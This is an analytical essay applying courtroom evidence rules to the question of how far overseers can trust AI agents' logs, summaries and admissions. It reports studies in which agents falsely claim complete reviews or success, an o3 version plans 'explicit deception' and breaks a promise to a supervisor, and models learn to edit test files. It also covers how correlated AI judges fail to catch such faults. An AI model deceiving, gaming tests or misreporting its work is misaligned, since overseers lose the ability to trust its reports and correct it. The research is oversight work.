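*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a real case in which a user asked a computer-operating agent for one video. The agent recorded three clips and claimed to have finished the job. Two existing automated judges passed the run. The *VeriCUA* verifier, which can inspect the machine after the agent stops, found the clips in the machine's media store and rejected the claim. The two judges' agreement was much weaker evidence than this direct check.

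### How often models make the same mistakes

Even if the log is complete, reviewers may all misread it in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked a wrong answer at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, whichever company made them. A model acting as judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Overseers who have an agent reviewed by a larger model from the same developer should expect the reviewer to overrate the agent.

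The effective number of judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), is one way to summarize the overlap. Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Two studies used this formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses.

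| Panel | Study | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine judges from seven model families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges (five small open models, two prompts each) | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| One GPT, one Claude and one Grok model | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
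| The six leading models above together | Hossain and colleagues | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six plus the five small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's main test, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99 percent of their unanimous verdicts. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they were independent. Some of those errors may be defensible readings, since people disagree about such sentences too, but on a different task the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges. Better ways of combining the votes barely helped.

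Getting the second opinion from another company's model helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were correlated about as strongly between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between the Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading and small models was much lower (0.07), which is why the mixed panel does best in the table. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

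The effective number doesn't measure accuracy. The majority vote of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed panel. An overseer who wants a single verdict may reasonably ask the best models, as long as nobody counts their agreement as three independent confirmations. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, a test that treated the ten judges' votes as independent found one system significantly better, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

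Copies of a single model provide even less independent evidence than different models do, though their errors aren't identical. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random starting point. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model had a 52.2 percent overlap, meaning about half of the faults found by either review appeared in both. A second pass by the same model therefore finds some new faults and may well be worth the small cost. An overseer can check any fault the copy reports, but a report of no faults is much weaker evidence, because both passes may have missed the kinds of fault the model is bad at detecting.

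An overseer also shouldn't assume that one review is worth much. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten current models reviewed one another's code, half of it wrong. The lenient ones accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong work, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct work. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong work than for correct work. If a reviewer accepts 80 percent of wrong changes and 95 percent of correct ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 for a fault, which would lower a 2 percent chance of a fault to 1.7 percent. The faults in the study were hard ones, in which the agent had built on an assumption that no longer held, and reviewers with more information might do better.

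These studies are good evidence that an overseer can't just multiply reviewers' verdicts and has to measure how much they overlap on the task at hand, although none of the studies had models judge whether an agent's log was truthful.

### Whether experts can be trusted to weigh freely

Schauer (2006), in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law*, disputes the idea that only juries need evidence rules. He argues that judges share many of jurors' mental failings and overestimate their ability to overcome them. Wittlin argues in *Binding Hercules* (2023) that a federal judge would probably prefer to see all the evidence, confident of handling the unreliable parts sensibly, but that a juror would feel the same. This preference comes from being the one who decides, so it is no sign of skill. An experienced safety engineer would presumably share it.

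A recent experiment supports Schauer on one skill that free weighing needs, telling authentic evidence from fake. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. They tended to accept fake images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training didn't help, and people were most confident about the kind of material they judged worst. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, similarly found that 1,054 people couldn't reliably tell news text written by language models from news text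 written by people.

An overseer's task is different, because the overseer already knows that software wrote the log and must judge whether someone has altered it. But readers in experiments by Dai and colleagues often failed to notice altered logs, so there is little reason to expect better results on this task. In the formula, a reader's impression that a log is genuine has a likelihood ratio of about one, however confident the reader is. Free weighing is therefore defensible only if the weight comes from evidence other than that impression, such as who could have edited the file and whether its fingerprint matches a copy held elsewhere.

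Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a similar rule for courts. If an opponent gives a specific reason to think that AI generated or altered an item, the party offering it would have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Courts would routinely consider where the item came from and who had held it. The proposal demands more than authentication ordinarily requires. If overseers adopted it, a developer whose agent had write access to its own log would have to show that the log is intact before anyone gave it weight.

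Models that review other models can have trouble discounting evidence too. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) studied agents that make short videos on request, and judges that check whether the requested event, such as a woman drinking from a mug, happens on screen. When three open-weight judges also received the agent's account of its work, they accepted 78 to 90 percent of clips in which the event was visibly missing, and they rejected correct clips that didn't match the account. Leading closed models did not make this mistake. The proposed remedy is to show a judge only the evidence that can establish the point it is checking.

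Thayer's explanation applies here too. The weaker judges behave much as critics of juries feared jurors would, so an overseer who relies on them should not show them the agent's account. The stronger judges can apparently read it safely, at least on this task. Whether to exclude the account therefore depends on whether the particular judge performs better without it, which the overseer can test.

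Even a capable reader may judge better with less material. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviewed its work better in a fresh session, where it saw only the finished product, than when it reviewed the work twice in the session that produced it. The second review in the same session showed no clear benefit over the first. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* gives a formal reason why excluding even relevant evidence can help. Processing evidence takes effort, so removing a weak item can lead jurors to spend that effort on a better one. A reviewer given a 300-step log and a clear summary of it faces a similar choice about where to spend effort.

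Courts have trouble acting on this, because a judge who reads an item in order to rule on it can't forget it afterward. In *Which Evidence Law?*, a reply to Schauer, Sinnott-Armstrong notes that a second judge could screen the evidence, but that this would be too cumbersome for busy courts. Overseers who use models as reviewers can easily keep the two steps separate. The web shop could give one session only the changed lines and the test output and ask what happened. It could then give a separate session the agent's account as well and compare the answers. The account would remain available to anyone who wanted it.

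### Refusing a weak record to get a better one

In *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988), Dale Nance defends exclusion as a way to bring more information before the court, a reason that does not depend on how well anyone weighs evidence. He argues that evidence law expects a party to present the best evidence reasonably available on a disputed fact. In the standard example, a party who wants to prove what a contract contains must normally produce the original. A witness's recollection would be better than nothing, but the court refuses it because it expects to get the contract instead. Nance thinks many exclusionary rules, including the hearsay rule, serve the same purpose.

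This is a serious challenge to Bentham's argument, which takes the available evidence as given. Suppose that, in the invented case, an outside auditor approves an agent if the chance of a violation in a run is below 1.5 percent. If the auditor gives the agent's denial its correct weight, the estimate falls from 2 percent to 1.2 percent, and the developer has no reason to build an independent record. If the auditor refuses to count the denial, the estimate stays at 2 percent and the developer needs other evidence to get approval. An independent record that shows no violation lowers the estimate to about 0.1 percent. The auditor can then count the denial too, which lowers it to 0.06 percent, and ends up with far more information than it gave up by excluding the denial at first.

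Sinnott-Armstrong objects that an expert can get the same result without excluding anything. A judge can ask for better evidence, or announce that direct evidence will count for much more, and "lawyers will have to respond or lose". A regulator with the power to stop a release could likewise require an independent log.

Many overseers have less power than that. An internal safety team may learn on Thursday that a release is due on Friday and that the harness log is the only record. Refusing to read the log would then be perverse, because it is too late to create a ledger of past runs. A developer who expects the team to read the log anyway will not bother to build a ledger. A rule that the team announces months earlier, and that managers have agreed to enforce, is harder to get around than a promise to weigh the evidence sensibly on the day. But if everyone expects the team to waive the rule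 under pressure, it gives developers no incentive to build a ledger.

Nance's principle also limits what an overseer should refuse, because it applies only when a party could reasonably have offered better evidence. Courts, for example, accept a copy of a document if the original was lost through no fault of the party offering the copy. Recording a coding agent's model calls and file changes from outside costs little, so its developer has a poor excuse for offering only the harness log. A developer has a better excuse if the agent works through an employee's browser and personal accounts.

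The principle also constrains the side that offers the evidence, so it gives no reason to ignore records that count against that side. An auditor can refuse to accept a clean harness log as proof of compliance and still act on a skipped test it records. Overseers can keep admissions for the same reason, which preserves most of the appeal of free weighing.

The developer could not have kept a better record of why the agent skipped the refund test, so the best-evidence principle lets her consider the agent's explanation. But if the agent claims it misunderstood the rule about approvals, she has little to check that claim against and should probably give it little weight.

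## Whether routine makes an agent's logs and summaries trustworthy

A harness logs every run in much the same way, and an agent ends nearly every run with a summary. Businesses keep their accounts in a similarly routine way, and courts accept those accounts without hearing from the clerks who made them. But judges have given fairly specific reasons for trusting ledgers, and those reasons fit some of an agent's records much better than others, so routine alone is not enough reason for an overseer to believe a log or summary.

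### Why courts trust ledgers

Rule 803(6) contains the hearsay exception for business records. In the U.S. Congress printing of the federal rules, it has five conditions:

- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the event.
- The organization kept the record in the course of a regular activity.
- Making such records was a regular practice of that activity.
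- A custodian or other qualified witness shows all this, in person or by certificate.
- The opponent does not show that the source of the information, or the way someone prepared the record, indicates "a lack of trustworthiness".

A court would not need this exception for a harness log, because machine output isn't hearsay under the current definition, but the reasons behind the exception are still useful to an overseer. Judge Frank, in *Hoffman v. Palmer* (1942), quoted three of them from Wigmore. Habit keeps a clerk accurate through inertia. The people who deal with the business would almost certainly notice a false entry. A clerk who owes the record to an employer also risks disgrace for getting it wrong, which Wigmore thought the most powerful of the three reasons. Frank also quoted an English judge, who said that lying is more work than telling the truth because "the process of invention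 implies trouble".

### The railway's accident report

Frank's case began on the evening of December 25, 1940, when a locomotive struck a Ford coupe at a crossing in West Stockbridge, Massachusetts. The crash severely injured the driver, Hoffman, and killed his wife. He sued, alleging that the crew had failed to ring a bell or blow a whistle and that the engine lacked a proper headlight. Two days after the crash, an assistant superintendent of the railroad interviewed the engineer, who signed the transcript. The engineer died before the trial. The railroad's trustees tried to introduce his statement as a business record and offered to prove that the railroad regularly took such statements. The trial judge excluded it, and two higher courts agreed with him, for different reasons.

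Frank reasoned that "regular course of business" had always meant more to lawyers than doing something regularly, and that it excluded records whose makers had a powerful motive to misrepresent. He contrasted two reports by streetcar conductors. One court had admitted a conductor's ordinary trip report to help show whether a woman had been on board, because he had no dispute in mind when he wrote it. Another court had refused a conductor's accident report, although his employer required one after every accident. Frank also recalled an earlier court's remark that "the waves are almost always mountain high" in the formal statements ship's officers made after a disaster.

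Justice Douglas, writing for the Supreme Court in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), upheld the exclusion but focused on the report's purpose. A railroad needs payrolls and bills of lading to run trains, but accident statements are mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". If regularity were enough, Douglas wrote, any business could set up a system for recording its own version of accidents and get them all admitted.

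Courts have accepted some accident reports as evidence. Dignan's *Evidence-Hearsay-Admissibility of Accident Reports* describes a 1962 case about a report that a seaman's superior wrote to accompany the seaman's compensation claim. Two of the three appeal judges thought the report admissible, for different reasons.

Frank's and Douglas's tests can give different answers for an agent's log. Suppose the web shop keeps a separate audit log that nobody opens unless there is a dispute. The log does poorly on Douglas's test, because the shop doesn't need it to sell anything. It may still pass Frank's test if a fixed program writes it and nobody with a stake can influence the entries. Frank's test is the better guide to whether to believe a record, since intending to use a record in a dispute doesn't make it false. But only Douglas's test accounts for the risk that a record nobody uses in daily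 work could be faulty for months before anyone finds out.

The company also chooses what its audit log contains. *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a ComplexDiscovery tutorial for lawyers who handle electronic records, includes a model essay that calls an agent's log "the first draft of its operator's defense". In one of the essay's examples, a log records who approved an action but not how long that person looked at it, so it can prove that a human approved the action but not that they considered it. A tutor in the tutorial then challenges the essay, and its claim that logs are designed for the operator's defense fails because engineers usually choose log fields for debugging and cost. Someone still designed the log, though, and an overseer should find out how they did it.

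### Ledgers and accident reports in an agent's run

Wigmore's point about detection is the easiest to apply to an agent, because an overseer can ask what would go wrong in ordinary work if a record were false.

| Record | What depends on it | Would an error come to light in ordinary work? | Closer to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The running text that the harness sends back to the model | The agent's next step | Often, because the agent would act on wrong information | Ledger |
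| The agent's notes for its own later use | The agent's later steps | Often | Ledger, unless someone grades the notes |
| A separate audit log | Nothing until a dispute | Rarely | Ledger in how software writes it, accident report in how people use it |
| The agent's closing summary | The developer's decision to approve | Only if she checks | Accident report |

A tired clerk forgets an entry now and then, but a software harness that drops one kind of entry drops it in every run, as SWE-agent did with rejected tool calls. The harness's regularity is a good reason to believe the entries in a log, but not to think the log is complete.

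Summaries are routine only in that the agent writes one each time. The model words each one anew, and any habits it has come from its training. Errors are also unlikely to be caught, because the reader usually won't open the log. False summaries are penalized only if the people and programs that train the agent detect them and score them lower.

### What an agent stands to gain

The railroad's engineer risked losing his job and perhaps being held responsible for a death. An agent's nearest thing to a motive comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

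Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. It was important that the two preferences differed, because a model that knew only what its grader liked might have inferred that its developers liked the same thing.

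Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, in a coding task it would fail if it kept the promise. Each rate below comes from about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

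In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late version described its plan as "explicit deception" in its reasoning. It then made the promise, used the tool and didn't tell the user. A second test pressured models to falsify regulatory reports, which is closer to falsifying a log. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one. The late version also followed the grader's supposed preferences on matters with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code.

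The 9 percent is as informative as the 87, because it suggests that the late version told the truth when it expected the truth to score well. An overseer therefore can't judge an agent's stake in a record from the kind of record alone, the way Frank could with an accident report. The stake also depends on who the agent expects to score the record, and for what.

The experiment used a single training run of one model family, with short tasks. As a side effect, reading either set of documents made the early version break its promise less often. So the exact percentages matter less than the change between early and late training.

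Training can also teach an agent a narrower habit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models on coding tasks scored by tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. After training, the coding style of one model, a version of gpt-oss-120b, followed the grader's supposed preference much more closely, with the average gap rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. For the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without any wider concern for what its grader wants. The skip in the payment case is consistent with either explanation.

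The result suggests that if developers reliably reward accurate reports of failure, the threat of censure can keep an agent's records accurate, roughly as Wigmore thought it did for a clerk's. The effect may last only as long as the agent expects someone to check, and training an agent to confess raises other problems.

### How often summaries are wrong

Published rates of false summaries run from under 5 percent to more than half, largely because researchers count different things. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a measure that is hard to dispute. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. For each file, a script then checked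 whether the agent had received at least one line unique to that file, so an agent that read one such line of a 500-line file got credit for the whole file.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Missed files and disclosed it | Missed files and didn't mention it | Missed files and claimed a complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
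| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80 percent misled the reader, either by claiming to be complete or by not mentioning the gap. The agents had working tools, and nobody had pressed them to lie. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

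For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. This standard is strict, since one overconfident sentence is enough to fail an otherwise accurate report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for cases where an agent created a false impression of success after a failure that the user would want to know about. It describes such cases as rare but "non-negligible", given how much code agents now write.

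In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the code and assured the user that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after the user objected. Its new routine discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a problem like this. The user caught this error by running the program, which might not have revealed a payment bug that appears only when a request times out.

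How often a single model misreports its work can vary widely by task. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) puts Fable 5's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6 percent, down from 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 runs out of 100. An overseer who read only the system card would badly underestimate the problem in file reviews.

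False statements also tend to favor the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build and improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the record of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with it. In one of the nine, a model reported that its web-research agent was complete and that every citation checked out, although it had received feedback one round earlier that no citations matched. The numbers are small, but careless errors would presumably be less one-sided. A business whose record-keeping errors always favored it would probably lose the benefit of Rule 803(6).

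Many agents delegate parts of a job to subagents and then report on the whole. If people passed on each other's claims this way, a court would call it hearsay within hearsay. Smyth and colleagues found that requiring agents to delegate led them to cover more files, but most reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. They also quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

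### When a summary can stand in for the log

Courts often use summaries of bulky records, under a rule that doesn't depend on trusting whoever wrote the summary. Rule 1002 requires a party to produce the original document. Rule 1006 makes an exception for material that a court can't conveniently examine, such as ten years of bank statements. The party may offer a summary, chart or calculation instead, but must let the other parties examine or copy the underlying records at a reasonable time and place.

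A summary admitted under *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* is evidence, and often the only version of the records that a jury will see. Some judges had told jurors that these summaries were "not evidence", an error corrected in the committee's note to an amendment that took effect in December 2024. A judge may still exclude a summary that is argumentative or that doesn't accurately reflect the records behind it.

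This is a good model for agents, since nobody will read a 300-step log for every run. The developer can work from the summary as long as the log still exists, she can access it, and someone checks a share of the summaries. In court the other side has every reason to check, but a company has to assign someone to do it. The company could make checking easier by requiring the agent to cite the log entry behind each claim. The checker would then see at once that "All tests pass" doesn't match its cited entry, "239 passed, 1 skipped".

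A Rule 1006 summary can prove only what is in the underlying records. The agent's list of the files it changed can meet that standard, but its theory of why customers paid twice can't, because the theory is an opinion about the shop's software and not a summary of the log.

Reviewers also need to check in both directions between the summary and the log. Tracing each sentence of a summary back to the log exposes false claims but not omissions, and Grok-4.6 misled readers mostly by omission. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the log and check whether the summary mentions the failed tests, blocked actions and unread files. Software can do much of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares a report with the log of the work that preceded it. On 419 reports, the detector scored 93 percent on a measure that balances missed cases against false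 alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when asked to find unfaithful claims.

The prospect of a check may improve the summaries themselves. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined cases in which an agent claimed success but the state of the system showed that it had failed. The rate of these false claims was 3 percent in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44 to 52 percent in settings without one. The settings also involved different tasks, so the check may not explain the whole difference, but the result fits Wigmore's point about detection.

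### What silence in a log can show

Overseers often rely on what a log doesn't contain. For example, a developer might argue from the lack of a log entry that the agent never touched customer data. Courts allow a similar argument under Rule 803(7). A party may use the absence of an entry in a business record to prove that something didn't happen, if the business regularly kept records of that kind of matter, unless the opponent shows that the source or other circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

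The condition about regular record-keeping matters most. If a hotel writes down every guest, a missing name is good evidence that the person didn't stay there. But if it writes down only guests who pay by card, a missing name is almost no evidence about whether someone who carries cash stayed there.

The absence of a log entry is stronger evidence that an event didn't happen when the log records such events more reliably. Suppose again that an agent breaks a rule in 2 percent of its runs, and that the log never shows a violation in a run without one.

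| Share of violations that the log captures | Probability of a violation when the log is silent |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| None | 2.0% |

An auditor who doesn't know the share can't tell which row applies. The share also has to be for the kind of event in question. A harness might capture 99 percent of all commands but none of the ones it rejects. A missing entry would then be excellent evidence that a command wasn't executed, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had attempted it. For the same reason, Zhao counts a missing grant against a firm only if the log of grants is complete.

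A company can avoid some of these arguments by recording zeros. If the build server writes "skipped: 0" after every run in which no test was skipped, a missing line points to a fault in the logging rather than a run with no skipped tests.

The current wording of *Rule 803*, a federal rule, splits the burden of showing whether a log is complete. The party relying on a missing entry has to show that the business regularly kept such records, and the opponent has to show any reason for distrust. An older version required that nothing indicate untrustworthiness but didn't specify who had to prove it. According to a U.S. Courts document, the rules committee noticed this ambiguity while rewriting the rules in plainer language.

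That choice suits lawsuits, in which the opponent can demand documents and question the record-keeper, but it suits outside audits poorly because the developer usually holds the evidence, as in the Horizon cases. A developer who relies on the absence of a log entry should therefore have to show that the log would have recorded the action, for example by running known actions through the harness or comparing the log with an outside record. Likewise, an auditor who can't find an approval for a skipped test needs reason to think the approval system would have held one before she accuses the shop of skipping the test without approval. The shop should still have to give her the access she needs to find out.

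### When the log itself is gone

A missing log is harder to interpret than a missing entry. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and that can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than needed to repair the harm. For harsher measures, the judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party.

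An adverse inference is a presumption that a missing record would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. This makes sense when someone destroyed the record because of what was in it, but much less sense when a server deletes every log after 30 days, because favorable logs are deleted too.

Missing logs are evidence of violations if logs go missing more often from runs that broke a rule, and an overseer can check this without proving intent. Suppose the shop's agent has broken a rule in 20 of 1,000 runs, and 50 logs are missing. If a disk failure had destroyed logs at random, about one of the 20 violating runs would be missing its log. If the code host's records show that ten are, then 20 percent of the runs without logs broke the rule, compared with about 1 percent of the others, and the overseer has good reason to worry about the next missing log. This holds whether the agent deleted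 the logs, an employee did, or the agent's riskiest commands happen to crash the logger.

Nance's best-evidence principle also gives an overseer a reason to be stricter than Rule 37(e). The overseer could refuse to approve any run without a log, even one they believe was probably fine, to encourage reliable storage.

The agent's summary may be the only record left. Under Rule 1004, a court accepts other evidence of a document's contents when all the originals are gone, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed them in bad faith. An overseer can likewise use the summary, but without the main protection of Rule 1006, which is the chance to check a summary against the originals. Some harnesses create this problem by design, because they condense a long run and discard the original text. A harness may need to shorten what the model sees, but it can do so without deleting the only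 full copy.

### European duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and under Article 26(6), organizations that use the systems must also keep the logs for an appropriate period of at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. Much of the Act took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation (2026/1744), in force since July 27, had already postponed the logging duties, as ComplexDiscovery explains. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even then, a web shop's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk.

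A technical standard may arrive sooner. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, went to its final draft ballot on August 28, 2026.

These duties will make logs more regular, and the retention period will help when harm is discovered late. But six months may be too short for a billing error that customers notice only at the end of the year. As Zhao notes, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

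## Whether an agent's admissions, denials and explanations of itself can be believed

Suppose the developer in the payment case asks the agent whether it skipped any tests, and it replies, "Yes, I marked the refund test as skipped. It fails at random, and I thought skipping it was allowed." The agent has admitted an act, made a claim about the test and given a reason. Courts accept admissions more readily than most out-of-court statements, but only some of their reasons for doing so concern whether an admission is true.

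### Why courts accept admissions, and when they want more

If a customer sued the web shop over a double charge, the shop couldn't use the hearsay rule to keep out its own earlier statements. Rule 801(d)(2) lets a party offer the opposing party's statements, including what its employees said about their work. The drafters' notes, reprinted by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, describe the admissibility of such statements as "the result of the adversary system" and say that no guarantee of trustworthiness is required. The speaker needn't have known the facts firsthand, and the statement needn't have been damaging when it was made. The party can't object to the lack of cross-examination either. The treatise section *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* explains that a party "does not need to cross-examine himself".

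An outside auditor could borrow this rule. The shop chose the agent, gave it access to the payment code and holds the logs that could prove an admission wrong, so it is fair to make the shop answer for what its agent admits. The rule is much less useful to the developer, because she wants to know what happened and it would let in a false admission as readily as a true one. According to a document from U.S. Courts, most such statements are reliable in practice because they usually hurt the party and concern things it knows about. An overseer can't assume that an agent's admissions hurt the agent or concern things it knows about.

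The exception for statements against interest does depend on truth. Under Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may admit an unavailable speaker's statement if it was so likely to cost the speaker money or expose them to liability that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. If the statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability and is offered in a criminal case, the judge must also find that the circumstances clearly show it to be trustworthy. Since December 2024, the judge has had to consider any evidence that supports or undermines the statement when making that finding. In *Williamson*, the drug courier's case, the Supreme Court limited the exception to the remarks that are themselves damaging. Under that limit, the agent's admission that it skipped the test could qualify, but its excuse could not.

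A confession can be false even when it harms the person who makes it. *Opper v. United States* (1954) concerned a supplier whose goggles the Air Force had rejected for its survival kits, then accepted after an Air Force employee named Hollifield argued for them. Opper told the FBI that he had later handed Hollifield $1,000 in cash, but he called it a loan. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such statements can't support a conviction without substantial independent evidence that they are trustworthy. It worried that the zeal of investigators, or a suspect's weakness under strain, "may tinge or warp the facts of the confession". It required the same support for statements that give an innocent explanation of conduct.

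The prosecution had records of a phone call from Hollifield's home to Opper, a $1,000 check that Opper cashed, and a plane ticket in Hollifield's name to Opper's city. These records supported the claim that Opper paid Hollifield, but they could not show directly whether the money was a loan or a bribe. Opper had no receipt, Hollifield had repaid nothing, and the jury had to infer the purpose from what the two men did.

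### What an admission costs an agent

The harm from an agent's admission usually falls on the company that runs it. The closest thing to harm for the agent itself is a lower score in training. If graders mark down answers that report a failure, training makes such reports rarer. When an agent trained this way still reports a failure, it probably had good grounds, because nothing in its training favored false reports of failure. Its denials are weak evidence, because training favored them whether or not they were true.

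If graders reward every admission, the cost disappears, and with it the reason behind Rule 804(b)(3). The model could earn reward by admitting things it hadn't done. Rewarding only accurate admissions avoids this, but they are then only as good as the grader's ability to recognize them. (The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues is a reason to take this seriously, since the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.)

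Training can also reward only success at the task, which leaves honesty about failure largely to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on puzzles that involve combining four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model had already learned from examples to report its failures, but the reward now depended only on the solution. The 20 resulting models solved fairly similar shares of the puzzles, from 34 to 49 percent, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent.

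A tiny difference in training could change how often a model admitted failure. In one test, Feng and colleagues restarted training ten times from the same saved midpoint and changed only the random sampling of answers. The resulting versions admitted between 11 and 88 percent of their failures. That was the widest spread of eight such tests, and most of the experiments used models far smaller than a commercial coding agent. Still, an admission rate measured in one version may not hold for another trained by exactly the same recipe. The team made the rate more consistent by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed attempts, though this made the smallest models somewhat worse at solving puzzles.

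The prompt can also affect whether an agent admits failure. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small Qwen model tried to repair code whose tests could not all pass. When the tests were off limits and the prompt included "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it marked 4 of 12 jobs as done, although its written reports still disclosed the problem. It hid the failure in none of 36 runs, so the true rate of concealment in that setup is probably below about 8 percent.

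Other models do worse. *The Agent Knew* (2026) looked at agents that took an action after reading the fact that made it forbidden. Afterward, 5 percent of Gemma-4's reports were false, compared with 7 percent of gpt-oss's, 46 percent of Qwen3.8's and 71 percent of Muse's.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to remove the penalty for admissions without rewarding false ones. The company's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives its answer and then, on request, a separate confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got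 by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. Their argument doesn't require the confession's judge to be hard to fool. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader earns more reward on average. When the model then has to confess, it could try to trick the judge too, again with a 50 percent chance of success. But it can easily point to the line where it cheated, and the judge can easily check that line. If this works more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward on average.

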